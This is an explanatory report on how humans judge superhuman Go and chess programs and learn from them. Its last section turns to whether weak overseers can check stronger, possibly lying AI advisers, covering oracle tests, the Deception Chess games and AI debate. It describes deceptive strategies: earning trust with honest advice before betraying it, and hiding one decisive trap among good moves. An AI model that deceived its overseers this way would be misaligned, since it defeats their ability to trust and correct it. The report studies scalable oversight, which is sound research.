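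Some professionals had noticed the problem with Lee Sedol's wedge during the game. A post written that day in apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) says that Kim and his co-commentator could not find a way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. The same post says that Gu Li had reportedly called the move divine. Go Magic writes that modern programs support Kim's analysis and that Black was still comfortably ahead after the wedge, but it names no program and gives no figures.

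That does not make the wedge a mistake. If White was already losing, no move could be an error in the strict sense used with tablebases. In the same thread, Solomon, a strong amateur, argued that the wedge was the best move available because it created the most complications and so was most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. Judging a move in a lost position means considering how likely the opponent is to err as well as the position itself, and Lee seems to have done that very well.

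Maddison said that AlphaGo had given the wedge a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played, the same figure as for move 37, so it had probably spent little of its search on replies to the wedge before Lee played it. According to Google's account of the game, AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, immediately after the wedge. But Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well" until it became confused on move 87. If both are right, AlphaGo greatly overestimated its position for several moves after the mistake.

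Some of AlphaGo's next moves baffled the commentators. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* (2016) reports that they wondered whether these were mistakes or unusual strategies that would work out later. They had reason to hesitate, because AlphaGo had won the first three games and some of its strange moves had turned out well. A judge who assumes that such a player's strange moves are good will usually be right, as the earlier calculation with the 70% judge showed, but will also accept some real blunders.

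DeepMind's staff knew how AlphaGo could fail, and they were quicker to suspect a real error than people who knew only how strong it was. While advising the team before the match, Fan had found what he called a big weakness. Another speaker in the documentary describes the program becoming "delusional", for example by treating a dead group of stones as alive. The team did not expect to fix this in time, and in game 4 a team member feared it was happening again.

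### The early fight in game 5

AlphaGo had White in the last game and again seemed to blunder early. Redmond said afterwards that move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Google added in its account of the game that the move might have been creative and effective.

Fan's later commentary in *Challenge Match* placed the problem ten moves further on. A group of white stones was in trouble on the left, and commentators had already found a strong continuation for White. AlphaGo instead exchanged move 58 for move 59, and the group died. Fan wrote that this was foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. But AlphaGo's estimate of its own chance of winning, which Fan had access to, had hardly changed.

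| After move | AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 26 | 56% |
| 68 | Over 70% |
| 80 | 76% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 106 | 86% |
| 144 | 92% |

The dead stones were still useful. Two moves later, White started an operation in the corner that would have failed earlier, because Black's best answer now allowed White to rescue the group on the left. Fan thought this might have been what AlphaGo gained from the sacrifice, but he also admitted that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game at once.

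AlphaGo's steady estimate does not show that the exchange was good, because its estimate before move 58 depended on the continuations it had found by then. If it had overlooked the winning continuation, the estimate would not drop when it played something else. In game 4, its estimate had stayed high even after a real mistake. The commentators who said that White had a better move may well have been right, but anyone who concluded that AlphaGo was now losing was probably wrong. Lee also seems to have been too optimistic. Fan thought that Lee's unexpected gains on the left led him to play too cautiously at move 79, which may have lost him the game.

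Fan's commentary also covers some less famous judgments, with mixed results. Many professionals thought Black should have chosen a different move in the opening fight, and many thought Black's move 143 was too passive. AlphaGo's analysis supported both judgments. Some thought Black's invasion at move 69 went too deep, but AlphaGo would have played the same move. In one variation, nearly every commentary expected a particular White reply, but AlphaGo would have played a different one. This comparison is somewhat fairer because AlphaGo was mostly evaluating Lee's moves rather than its own. However, Fan chose the examples, and AlphaGo could have been wrong.

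At move 40, AlphaGo jumped toward the center and loosely connected groups on both sides of the board. Fan wrote that the move had surpassed the experts' imagination, "but having seen it, we all agreed it was the right one". His comment describes players recognizing a strong move that they had not thought of themselves. He also explained in some detail how the stone limited Black at the top and helped White on the left, which makes his comment stronger evidence than praise without reasons. However, he was writing after the match as an adviser to DeepMind, and he does not record what anyone said before AlphaGo won.

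### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov had faced a similar problem in his 1997 rematch against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. In game 2, Deep Blue passed up the chance to win a pawn in order to place its pieces better. Kasparov did not believe that a computer could make such a move and hinted that a human had helped it. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022), he later admitted that he was wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. Even some programs released in 1997 could find the move.

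Kasparov recognized a strong positional move but wrongly thought it too good for a machine. Klein suggests that this was partly because he had trained with Fritz, a program that then had a reputation for grabbing pawns and evaluating positions poorly.

Kasparov had made the opposite mistake a game earlier. Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue played a puzzling rook move. Kasparov's team analyzed it and concluded that the computer must have calculated a checkmate 20 or more moves away. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's developers, later explained that a bug had caused the move.

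The commentators on AlphaGo's game 4 risked the same error when they wondered whether its bad moves had a deeper purpose. In both cases the judges could not settle the question from the board, so they relied on their opinion of the program. Judges who do this may dismiss a program's best moves if they underrate it, or invent reasons for its worst moves if they overrate it.

These beliefs can also affect how well someone plays. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual level against Deep Blue. Redmond thought Lee had not played in his own style in the first two games against AlphaGo.

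### How to count the hits and misses

People remember move 37 because it surprised the experts and AlphaGo then won, so it is weak evidence that professionals cannot recognize superhuman play. AlphaGo made 424 moves in games 2 to 5, and most accounts discuss only a handful. Moves that commentators predicted, such as AlphaGo's move 102 in game 1, get little attention. Redmond said he had been expecting something like move 102, although it clearly surprised Lee.

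An invented example shows how much this selection matters. Suppose 20 of the 424 moves were real errors, and a commentator called 12 moves mistakes and was right about 6. The commentator would have caught only 30% of the errors but correctly accepted 398 of the 404 good moves. Remembering only the six false alarms, or only the six correct calls, would make the commentator's judgment seem much worse or much better than it was.

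Researchers could make a rough count from recordings of the live commentary. They would write down every clear verdict given before the next move, and the reasons for it, and ignore anything said after the result. A much stronger modern program could then grade the moves by loss in winning chances as well as points, so that safe moves weren't unfairly marked down. Even KataGo has blind spots, so the researchers would also need to check disputed positions with other programs.

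Commentators talk about the moves that interest them, so their silence about a move may mean that they didn't notice it. They also knew which player was AlphaGo, and after the first three games its reputation affected what they said.

A proper experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers would show professionals a random sample of positions and first ask what they would play. They would then show them the actual move next to their own choice, without saying who had played it, and ask which was better. The actual moves would come from both AlphaGo and humans and would include known errors. This would measure how well the same people find and judge moves in the same positions.

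The experiment would need many more games than Lee and AlphaGo played. If professionals catch 70% of a program's errors, the experimenters would need about 80 errors to measure that figure to within 10 percentage points. At 20 errors every four games, as in the invented example, that would take 16 games.

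## What players learned to recognize after the machines became stronger

The commentators in Seoul had only minutes to judge each of AlphaGo's moves. Over the next few years, professionals studied the games of even stronger programs, and many began to play moves their teachers had told them to avoid. A player who adopts such a move may understand why it is good, may have memorized it, or may trust the program that played it, and it is impossible to tell which from the game record.

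Experiments can distinguish players who understand a move from those who remember it or trust its source. A player who understands the move should notice when a small change in the position makes it bad. Someone relying on memory will do well only in familiar positions, and someone relying on trust will do worse when not told where the move came from.

### Sixty wins and an unpopular corner move

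From 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017, an anonymous account that came to be called Master played fast online games against leading professionals and won 60 in a row. The player was a new version of AlphaGo. DeepMind claimed this version was three handicap stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

These results left little doubt about who was stronger. Against professionals with even a 5% chance of winning each game, Master would have won all 60 only about 5% of the time. But the wins don't show that any particular move was good.

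The early invasion at the 3-3 point was one of the moves that drew attention. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can take the corner away by playing on the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. The invader usually gets a small, safe territory there, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

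Teachers had long warned against invading a corner early. When the board is nearly empty, a wall can help in almost any direction, by supporting attacks or framing a large territory. Most players thought this was worth more than a small corner, so they waited to invade until other stones had made the wall less useful.

Master invaded early anyway and changed the moves that followed. In the older sequence, the invader finished with an exchange on the second line that helped the corner a little but let the opponent repair the wall. Master left out that exchange and played elsewhere. Players who studied the games came to see the unrepaired wall as less valuable than it looked, because it had weak points the invader could attack later. The invader also had the corner and the first move elsewhere on the board.

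Professionals began trying the early invasion in tournaments during 2017, and it soon became an ordinary opening move. They had changed their evaluation of a position they already knew well. The early invasion gives up influence for territory, while move 37 had given up territory for influence, so the new evaluation did not follow from any simple lesson from AlphaGo's play, such as "influence is worth more than people thought".

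A player can check part of the new reasoning by looking for the wall's weak points. It is much harder to check whether the corner and the free move together outweigh the wall, and many players probably accepted that they do because Master played that way.

### How much professional moves improved

The popularity of a single move cannot show whether professionals became better players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players learned from programs mostly in that part of the game.

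KataGo chose its own move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality of the human move was

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the quality is 97.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first departed from earlier games on move 10 would score 50, and one that departed on move 20 would score 40.

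Quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty had been falling, as expected when the collection grew and unused sequences became rarer, but it also jumped after 2016. The next table shows how quality and novelty were related. Its figures are sums of coefficients from Shin and colleagues' statistical model, and they compare each kind of move with ordinary moves before the strong programs appeared.

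| Kind of move | Before strong programs | After strong programs |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Ordinary moves improved by 0.6 percentage points of estimated winning chance each. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the total gain is roughly 18 points against an opponent who has not improved. New moves improved by about 1.1 points each. Before 2016, a professional who played a new move usually lowered their chance of winning, but this loss nearly disappeared in later years.

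The paper's title says that programs improved human decisions "by increasing novelty", but this result only weakly supports that claim. If one of the 60 moves in each game is the first new one, the extra improvement in those moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Leaving known openings earlier might have improved later moves too, but the model does not test this. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether novelty caused the improvement.

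### Did professionals just copy openings?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved by copying openings from programs without understanding them. In one test, they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016.

The quality of play also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of the sequences were new by move 21. Players even got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommended line.

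When measuring novelty, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, dated just before the strong programs appeared, so that a human who copied one of those games would no longer count as original. This hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These tests make it unlikely that professionals improved only by memorizing whole openings, but they are much weaker evidence against memorizing local patterns. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, much as chess players learn chunks and templates, and can use them in positions nobody has seen before. A 3-3 invasion on move 25 could be pure copying even though the whole position is new.

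A copied move can also differ from KataGo's first choice, because the player may have learned it from another program. A better test would search for each corner sequence separately and check whether play also improved where no known sequence applied.

Professionals may also have started to play more alike as they abandoned the old openings. A new opening counts as novel only the first time it is played, so players who adopt it later add nothing to the novelty score until they depart from it. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found players converging on fewer patterns after programs became stronger, as well as evidence that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilized.

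Their own study went beyond openings and measured how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another. KataGo predicted who would own each point at the end of the game. The researchers then placed an extra stone at random, many times, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They computed a single number from these connections, called strategic tension, which is high when settling one part of the board would affect many others.

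Professional games from 2016 onwards had more tension than earlier ones and came closer to those of Leela Zero, a strong public Go program. But the rise in tension had begun after 2008, and it peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were still much weaker than professionals, so it seems at least as likely that players began changing their style for reasons unrelated to the programs.

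More tension does not mean better play, since random moves produced the most tension for most of the game and beginners' games had more of it than masters' games. In balanced positions, people made more errors as the middle game went on, while the programs' error rates stayed low. Professionals evidently learned to accept more complicated positions, but it is less clear how well they learned to handle them.

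### Seeing the program's alternatives

AlphaGo's published games showed players the moves AlphaGo had played but not the ones it had rejected. Public programs were much more useful for study. From October 2017, a professional could run Leela Zero at home, enter any position, and see its estimate of who was winning, then try another move and see the program's reply.

An earlier study of Korean professionals suggests that players improved because of this access. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared 1.3 million moves with a program's choices in three periods: before AlphaGo beat Lee, between that match and October 2017, and from then until March 2020. Over the whole period, the average human move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points. Players did not improve much when they could only watch AlphaGo's moves,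 but they improved after the public programs arrived.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the programs' reasoning processes rather than from their moves alone. That is plausible, but the timing also fits several other explanations. Players had had more time by then to learn from the Master games. In December 2017, DeepMind released a teaching tool that gave AlphaGo's win rates for some 6,000 openings. A player with a program at home can also memorize far more good moves than one who has only a few dozen published games.

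The screen also shows little that could be called reasoning. A program might show that White's chance of winning falls from 54% to 49% after a certain move, and give the best reply, but the player still has to work out why. Playing through the alternatives helps, because the player can find the exact point at which a familiar plan fails. A player who already understands the position may get more from this than one who does not.

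### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

Game records show what happened to a whole profession, but not what any one player learned from a program. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a teaching experiment in chess that addressed this question. The researchers wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, then see whether leading grandmasters could learn them.

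AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers on the way to a decision. The researchers started with positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for a set of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers in the preferred line and the inferior line. (For ideas that consist of avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) They favored solutions that used as few of the numbers as possible. Each set of weights represented one "concept", and other positions that met the same condition served as examples of it.

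Most of the candidate concepts were not useful for teaching. The researchers trained an early version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested whether it then chose the full program's moves in other examples. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. At these rates, about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

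The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. In the first round, each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
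|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The puzzles in the last round were new, so the players could not have improved just by remembering earlier solutions.

In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The reason for the detour appears only in a later line, where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Black's pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, so White is better, but without that pawn move White would be losing.

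The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. When explaining another of AlphaZero's moves, the same player named the opponent's move it prevented and the pawn it protected, and described how it prepared a later pawn advance. Because these reasons are specific to that move, they are better evidence of understanding than general praise, although the player had already seen AlphaZero's analysis.

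The experiment with the grandmasters had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared the computer student's progress with the results of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they did not give any grandmaster unrelated AlphaZero puzzles to study. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked harder for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas.

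The numbers are also less certain than the paper suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But because each gain must be a whole number of puzzles, these results cannot produce an ordinary standard error below about 0.32, according to a calculation made for this report. With that standard error, the gain would still be statistically significant (p of about .02), but a wider spread of gains would weaken the evidence further.

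An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a different move of equal strength would have counted as a failure. The grandmasters also had to find the moves themselves, so the test did not measure whether they had become better at recognizing them.

### Putting a program's preference into words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they had no reliable way to describe the concepts. Press and Golubev (2026) tried to produce such descriptions automatically in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. Their motifs are features that a position either has or lacks, such as an extra pawn or a trapped bishop.

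The BinProp method uses a language model to write candidate motifs as short computer programs. It tests each motif on 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. BinProp keeps motifs that are more common in the better positions and do not overlap too much with others.

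To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp has an engine play several continuations after each move. BinProp then looks for motifs that appear after the better move but not after the weaker one. A language model turns the results into sentences.

Press and Golubev tested the motifs on three kinds of new positions: those that followed the better move and kept its advantage, those that followed the weaker move, and those that followed the better move but included a later mistake that lost the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three kinds. This scoring exposes superficial explanations, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may stay true after the advantage is gone.

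With the best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, the average score rose from 3.1% when the model only proposed explanations to 29.6% with BinProp. In Go, with the same method and KataGo's evaluations, it rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. These are large improvements from a low base, but with eight positions of each kind, tossing a coin for every position would average about 35%, by the author's calculation. The score penalizes real motifs because they tend to give similar positions the same answer, but the comparison still shows that they are far from a dependable guide to which move is better.

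Fifteen titled chess players then compared explanations from BinProp with ones that the same language model had written directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair of explanations made the same choice only 63% of the time. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved their play.

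Cui, Ling and Ng did test that in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), using written plans instead of motifs. They gave 30 university students chess puzzles with no description, with a solution from a chess manual, or with a plan that a language model had written from an engine's analysis. They then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning from each final position.

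The researchers also varied the opponent's replies. In one version, the opponent always played the engine's preferred move. In the other, the researchers asked the student to answer up to three good replies and continued with the one the student handled worst.

| Description given to the student | Opponent's preferred reply only | Worst of up to three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
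| Chess manual | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Language model | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Best possible score | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description helped. When the opponent played the expected moves, the language model's plans closed about 56% of the gap between unaided play and the best possible score. When the opponent could choose other replies, the plans closed only about 27%. For the manual's explanations, the figure fell less, from 45% to 33%. Some students evidently followed instructions without understanding them well enough to adapt, although the plans may also have left out what they needed.

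Students at every level gained from the descriptions. With the manual and the harder replies, those rated up to 1300 gained about 0.10 on average, and those rated above 1300 gained 0.07. But the students had the text in front of them while they played, and Cui and colleagues did not test them later without it, so the experiment does not show how much they learned.

In the same study, giving OpenAI's o3 model only the themes of a puzzle, such as "fork", did not improve its score (0.611, against 0.622 with no help). A plan describing concrete moves and replies raised the score to 0.813. People may respond differently, but a player who hears that a move "improves piece activity" still has to work out what to do when the opponent answers it.

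### Accepting a move without being able to argue

Most of the players in these studies knew, or could easily guess, that the moves they were learning from came from a strong program, so they accepted the moves partly because of the program's reputation. Lee Sedol said after his match that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right, but a player needs less knowledge to doubt an old rule than to understand an exception to it.

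Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, described a similar experience in a 2026 interview that Cui and colleagues quote. He thought people could still disagree with engines but had "lost the ability to explain why". A player who cannot explain such a disagreement and gives up a favorite move because the engine rates it poorly is trusting the engine's record.

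## Weak players with strong advisers who may be lying

A player who gives up a favorite move because an engine rates it poorly assumes that the engine is searching for the best move. That assumption is safe with Stockfish, but it may not be with a future AI system that understands its work better than the people who must approve it and that might have some reason to mislead them. AI researchers disagree about whether people could check such a system's work, and a few have used chess to argue the point or test it.

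### The dispute over checking AI systems' work

Optimists hold that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) gave this as one of five reasons to believe in OpenAI's plan for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Under the plan, AI systems would do much of the research and people would evaluate it.

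Leike argued that any game worth watching must be easier to judge than to play, because the audience has to see who is ahead and who is making great moves, while only a few people can play that well. He wrote that chess spectators can look at material and position, but conceded that evaluating a position well can be difficult.

Evidence from chess only partly supports him. Anyone can count pieces or read the final score. But the tournament amateurs in Lebanon evaluated positions only somewhat better than chance, and spectators who admire a grandmaster's move have often heard a commentator praise it first.

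Leike also pointed to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where reviewers spend about 12 hours on a paper that took at least 1,000 hours to write. Two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions, but they would have agreed on 62.5% by chance if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers.

He cautioned that work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge, citing the simple exploits that beat superhuman Go programs. He also cautioned that evaluation may lose much of its advantage when the evaluator can't try things out. Reviewers who suspect that a program contains a trap can't safely run it, and might find it easier to rewrite the program from scratch.

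Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defended the optimistic view in an exchange with John Wentworth. Wentworth had argued that people believe checking is easier than solving because they think of an unrepresentative class of problems, NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

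Christiano answered that the person asking can refuse a doubtful case. Someone who wants a tall pile of sand doesn't have to decide whether a borderline pile is tall, because they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a program that may never stop can ask for a different one. He agreed that in plenty of other cases checking is no easier than doing.

A chess player could follow Christiano's advice by rejecting every move they don't understand and asking for a plainer one. This would prevent some disasters, but the player would also miss many of the strong moves that make the adviser useful.

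Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, people can safely delegate almost anything. Wentworth doubts that they are, citing ordinary goods in his house. A refrigerator or a keyboard can have flaws that buyers never notice, so its maker has little reason to fix them. A reader who shared Christiano's view replied that this doesn't compare checking with building, and that noticing a refrigerator's flaws is still easier than building a better one. Both may be right, because a buyer can find checking far easier than building and still overlook a flaw that matters.

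Wentworth has also argued that people without expertise are bad at recognizing it because they don't know which questions to ask.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more broadly in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a powerful AI system will consider options that people do not, and that the world is too complicated for anyone to predict what the system's outputs will do. He concludes that no output simple enough for people to check would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI.

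Of the four, only Leike rests part of this argument on chess, and he uses Go for a caveat. Christiano and Wentworth drew on everyday objects and computer programs. Yudkowsky's points about checking are general, but he did suggest a chess experiment in which stronger players, some of them lying, would advise a weaker one.

Some kinds of work may be easier to evaluate than others. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes this point about different parts of alignment research.

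### A program that wants the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a similar test with programs as advisers. Each adviser is an "oracle", a program that can only send and receive messages and plays far better than the person it advises. At the start of a game, the player gets either an oracle designed to help them win or one designed to make them lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one they have. The odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice works better than following all of it, so the player benefits only if they can tell some of the good advice from the bad.

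Miller and colleagues suggested training programs to act as the player, both oracles and the opponent, much as AlphaZero learned chess, and later replacing the player program with people. The player would commit to a move before each piece of advice, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle proposed, so researchers would see exactly when advice changed a decision. They could also find how low the chance of an oracle being friendly must fall before the player ignores its advice. A cutoff of 40% would be worse than one of 20%.

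A player's willingness to follow advice does not prove that they can judge it, though. Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors, and the oracle knows which. The player should follow its suggestion whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, the player should follow an oracle that is hostile 85% of the time, even if they cannot judge its advice at all. A chess player in a hopeless position is in much the same situation, so Miller and colleagues wanted to track how the player rated their own chances.

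The hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. Whether a move looks good depends on the player, so the oracle would have to learn how people think about chess. If the opponent fails to punish a bad move, the player may notice the problem and stop listening. If the oracle gives too much good advice to gain trust, the player may reach a position they can win alone.

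The friendly oracle also struggles to persuade the player, because the best moves often look odd to people. It may have to choose moves that are both strong and convincing. A hostile oracle can copy anything the friendly one says about its good intentions.

Miller and colleagues used another game with doors to show when an oracle can prove by its actions, though not by its words, that it is friendly. One door hides a great prize, a second hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, one at a time, and the oracle makes a suggestion before each. A friendly oracle starts with the great prize. A hostile oracle would never reveal the great prize, because it could then withhold only the small one. A player who finds the great prize therefore knows that the oracle is friendly. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

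The game can also include a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, but only if the player opens its door second. The hostile oracle then gains by recommending the door with the great prize first and the trap second. Its first suggestion can be the same as a friendly oracle's, so good early advice no longer shows that the oracle is friendly.

Chess resembles the game with the trap because one move that allows checkmate outweighs dozens of good ones. A lying adviser can therefore give good advice for most of the game and still cause a loss. Miller and colleagues trained no oracles and reported no games.

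### Two games of Deception Chess

Yudkowsky's suggestion led to games with people. A user called Zane proposed rules for them on the web forum LessWrong on 25 October 2023, according to the forum's *Chess* page. A weak player would face a stronger opponent, with advice from three people stronger than either player. One adviser would try to help the weak player win, and the other two would try to make them lose.

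The advisers were supposed to explain their own reasoning, which they couldn't do if they were passing on an engine's moves. The plan also excluded test games between advisers, because these would let the player see who won, and people overseeing a powerful AI system might not have such a test.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers | Up to roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
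| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com |
| Time limit | 3 hours in total | 3 hours in total |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |

The ratings for the first game are guesses on the US Chess Federation scale. Chess.com's ratings for its programs are inflated, so the second opponent was probably weaker than 1400.

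*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player, Alex, sent the advisers a picture of the board after each move, and all four discussed it in a group chat. Alex beat a chess program, although the Elo formula gives a player rated 850 an expected score of only about 9% against an opponent rated 1250. It is hard to conclude much from this one game, because the program gave away pawns for no reason and nobody knows the ratings to within a hundred points.

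On move 17, one of the lying advisers recommended a pawn advance that was White's first big mistake. Zane did not object because he had overlooked Black's reply.

Four moves later, Zane and one of the liars favored moving the queen to d5. The other liar, who used the name Aphyer, also thought this was the best move, so he made up a warning that the queen could get trapped. Alex believed him and played a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped on d5, so the lie had saved Alex from the honest adviser's mistake. Such a rescue is unlikely when the advisers are as much stronger than the player as engines are than people.

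Aphyer had planned to earn Alex's trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray Alex, but the opponent collapsed before he got the chance. The first half of the plan worked, since Alex was 70% confident at the end that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex said that he focused on comparing the proposed moves instead of working out who was lying. He took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, and he avoided positions that looked risky. He said the advisers suggested many moves that he recognized as good but would not have considered himself, and that he found judging moves much easier than finding them. His account is evidence that the two tasks felt different to a weak player, but nobody tested whether he was in fact recognizing good moves.

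His caution also had a drawback. On move 30, Zane recommended a pawn advance that led to a simple winning endgame, but the advance looked like a sacrifice and nobody trusted it. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious. Miller and colleagues had expected a friendly oracle to face that choice.

In the second game, the player, Max, had Black. He twice made a move that nobody had suggested, apparently because he misread the notation. On move 22, a lying adviser named Blake told him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook immediately. White captured his queen on the next move and gave checkmate on move 34.

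Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. He had not realized there were two liars, but once he knew, he identified the second with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he identified both liars. Alex, who won, had trusted a liar. It is unclear whether Max already suspected Blake on move 22. If he did, he failed to act on the suspicion when he was short of time.

The advisers could rarely discuss more than the next move or two with Max, so they relied on general principles. This made Conor's job harder, because a liar can usually find a principle that supports a bad move. But to recognize the decisive blunder, Max only had to see that White could take his queen.

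Readers disagreed about whether confusion over notation had spoiled the experiment. One argued that people overseeing advanced AI will be confused about basic things too, and that preventing such errors is part of an adviser's job. Another replied that a beginner who kept misreading moves would lose even if all three advisers were honest. A few games with three honest advisers would have shown how much of the problem came from lying, but nobody reported any.

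Zane later wrote that he never organized more than two games. With one win in two games, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

### Questioning both sides

Richard Willis tried a simpler version in *AI debate*, a LessWrong post from November 2023. He posted two positions and asked readers to choose between two moves in each. He wrote the arguments for both sides, with an imaginary honest AI defending the better move and an imaginary liar defending the worse one.

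In the first position, participants could only read a finished debate about whether Black should offer a queen exchange or take White's queen at once. Offering the exchange was better, but only two of the five participants who stated a preference leaned towards it. The strongest of the five, rated about 2100, chose to take the queen. The position was a poor test because Black stood better after either move.

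The readers' reasons are more informative than the count. One reader, who put himself at about 1450 on Chess.com, at first agreed with the honest side. He changed his mind because its main line was too long for him to check and left out a simple reply he had found himself, which turned out to be the best one. Another reader chose correctly in part because the queen offer looked less human, and so seemed more likely to have come from an engine. This helped him guess correctly but gave him no information about the position.

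In the second position, readers could question the two advisers. The honest one recommended protecting a pawn by moving the h-pawn to h3, which left White about two pawns ahead according to an engine. The liar recommended pushing the h-pawn to h4 instead, which left White about two pawns behind.

The reader, who was rated about 1450, asked each adviser about several lines. He also pretended that he had decided to ignore them both, and asked which of two other moves was better. Either of those moves would have kept the game level, but he chose h4 and was 75% confident that the lying adviser was honest.

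His mistake fits Wentworth's remark about questions. The liar had claimed that Black could not safely capture a pawn on g4. The reader accepted this and used his questions to ask about a knight move that worried him more. He never asked the honest adviser about the capture, even though it was the reason h4 was a blunder. When he looked at the engine's analysis afterwards, he still couldn't see why Black was winning in the position reached after six more moves by each side.

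A reader rated about 1400 leaned toward the right adviser in both positions by checking whether each adviser had dealt with the opponent's obvious replies. The liars had skipped some. A more careful liar would have covered them, and this reader did not ask either adviser any questions.

No larger trials with lying chess advisers seem to have followed by 2026. The 2026 experiments by Cui and colleagues and by Press and Golubev used only explanations that were meant to be accurate, so they do not show how people cope with explanations written to deceive them.

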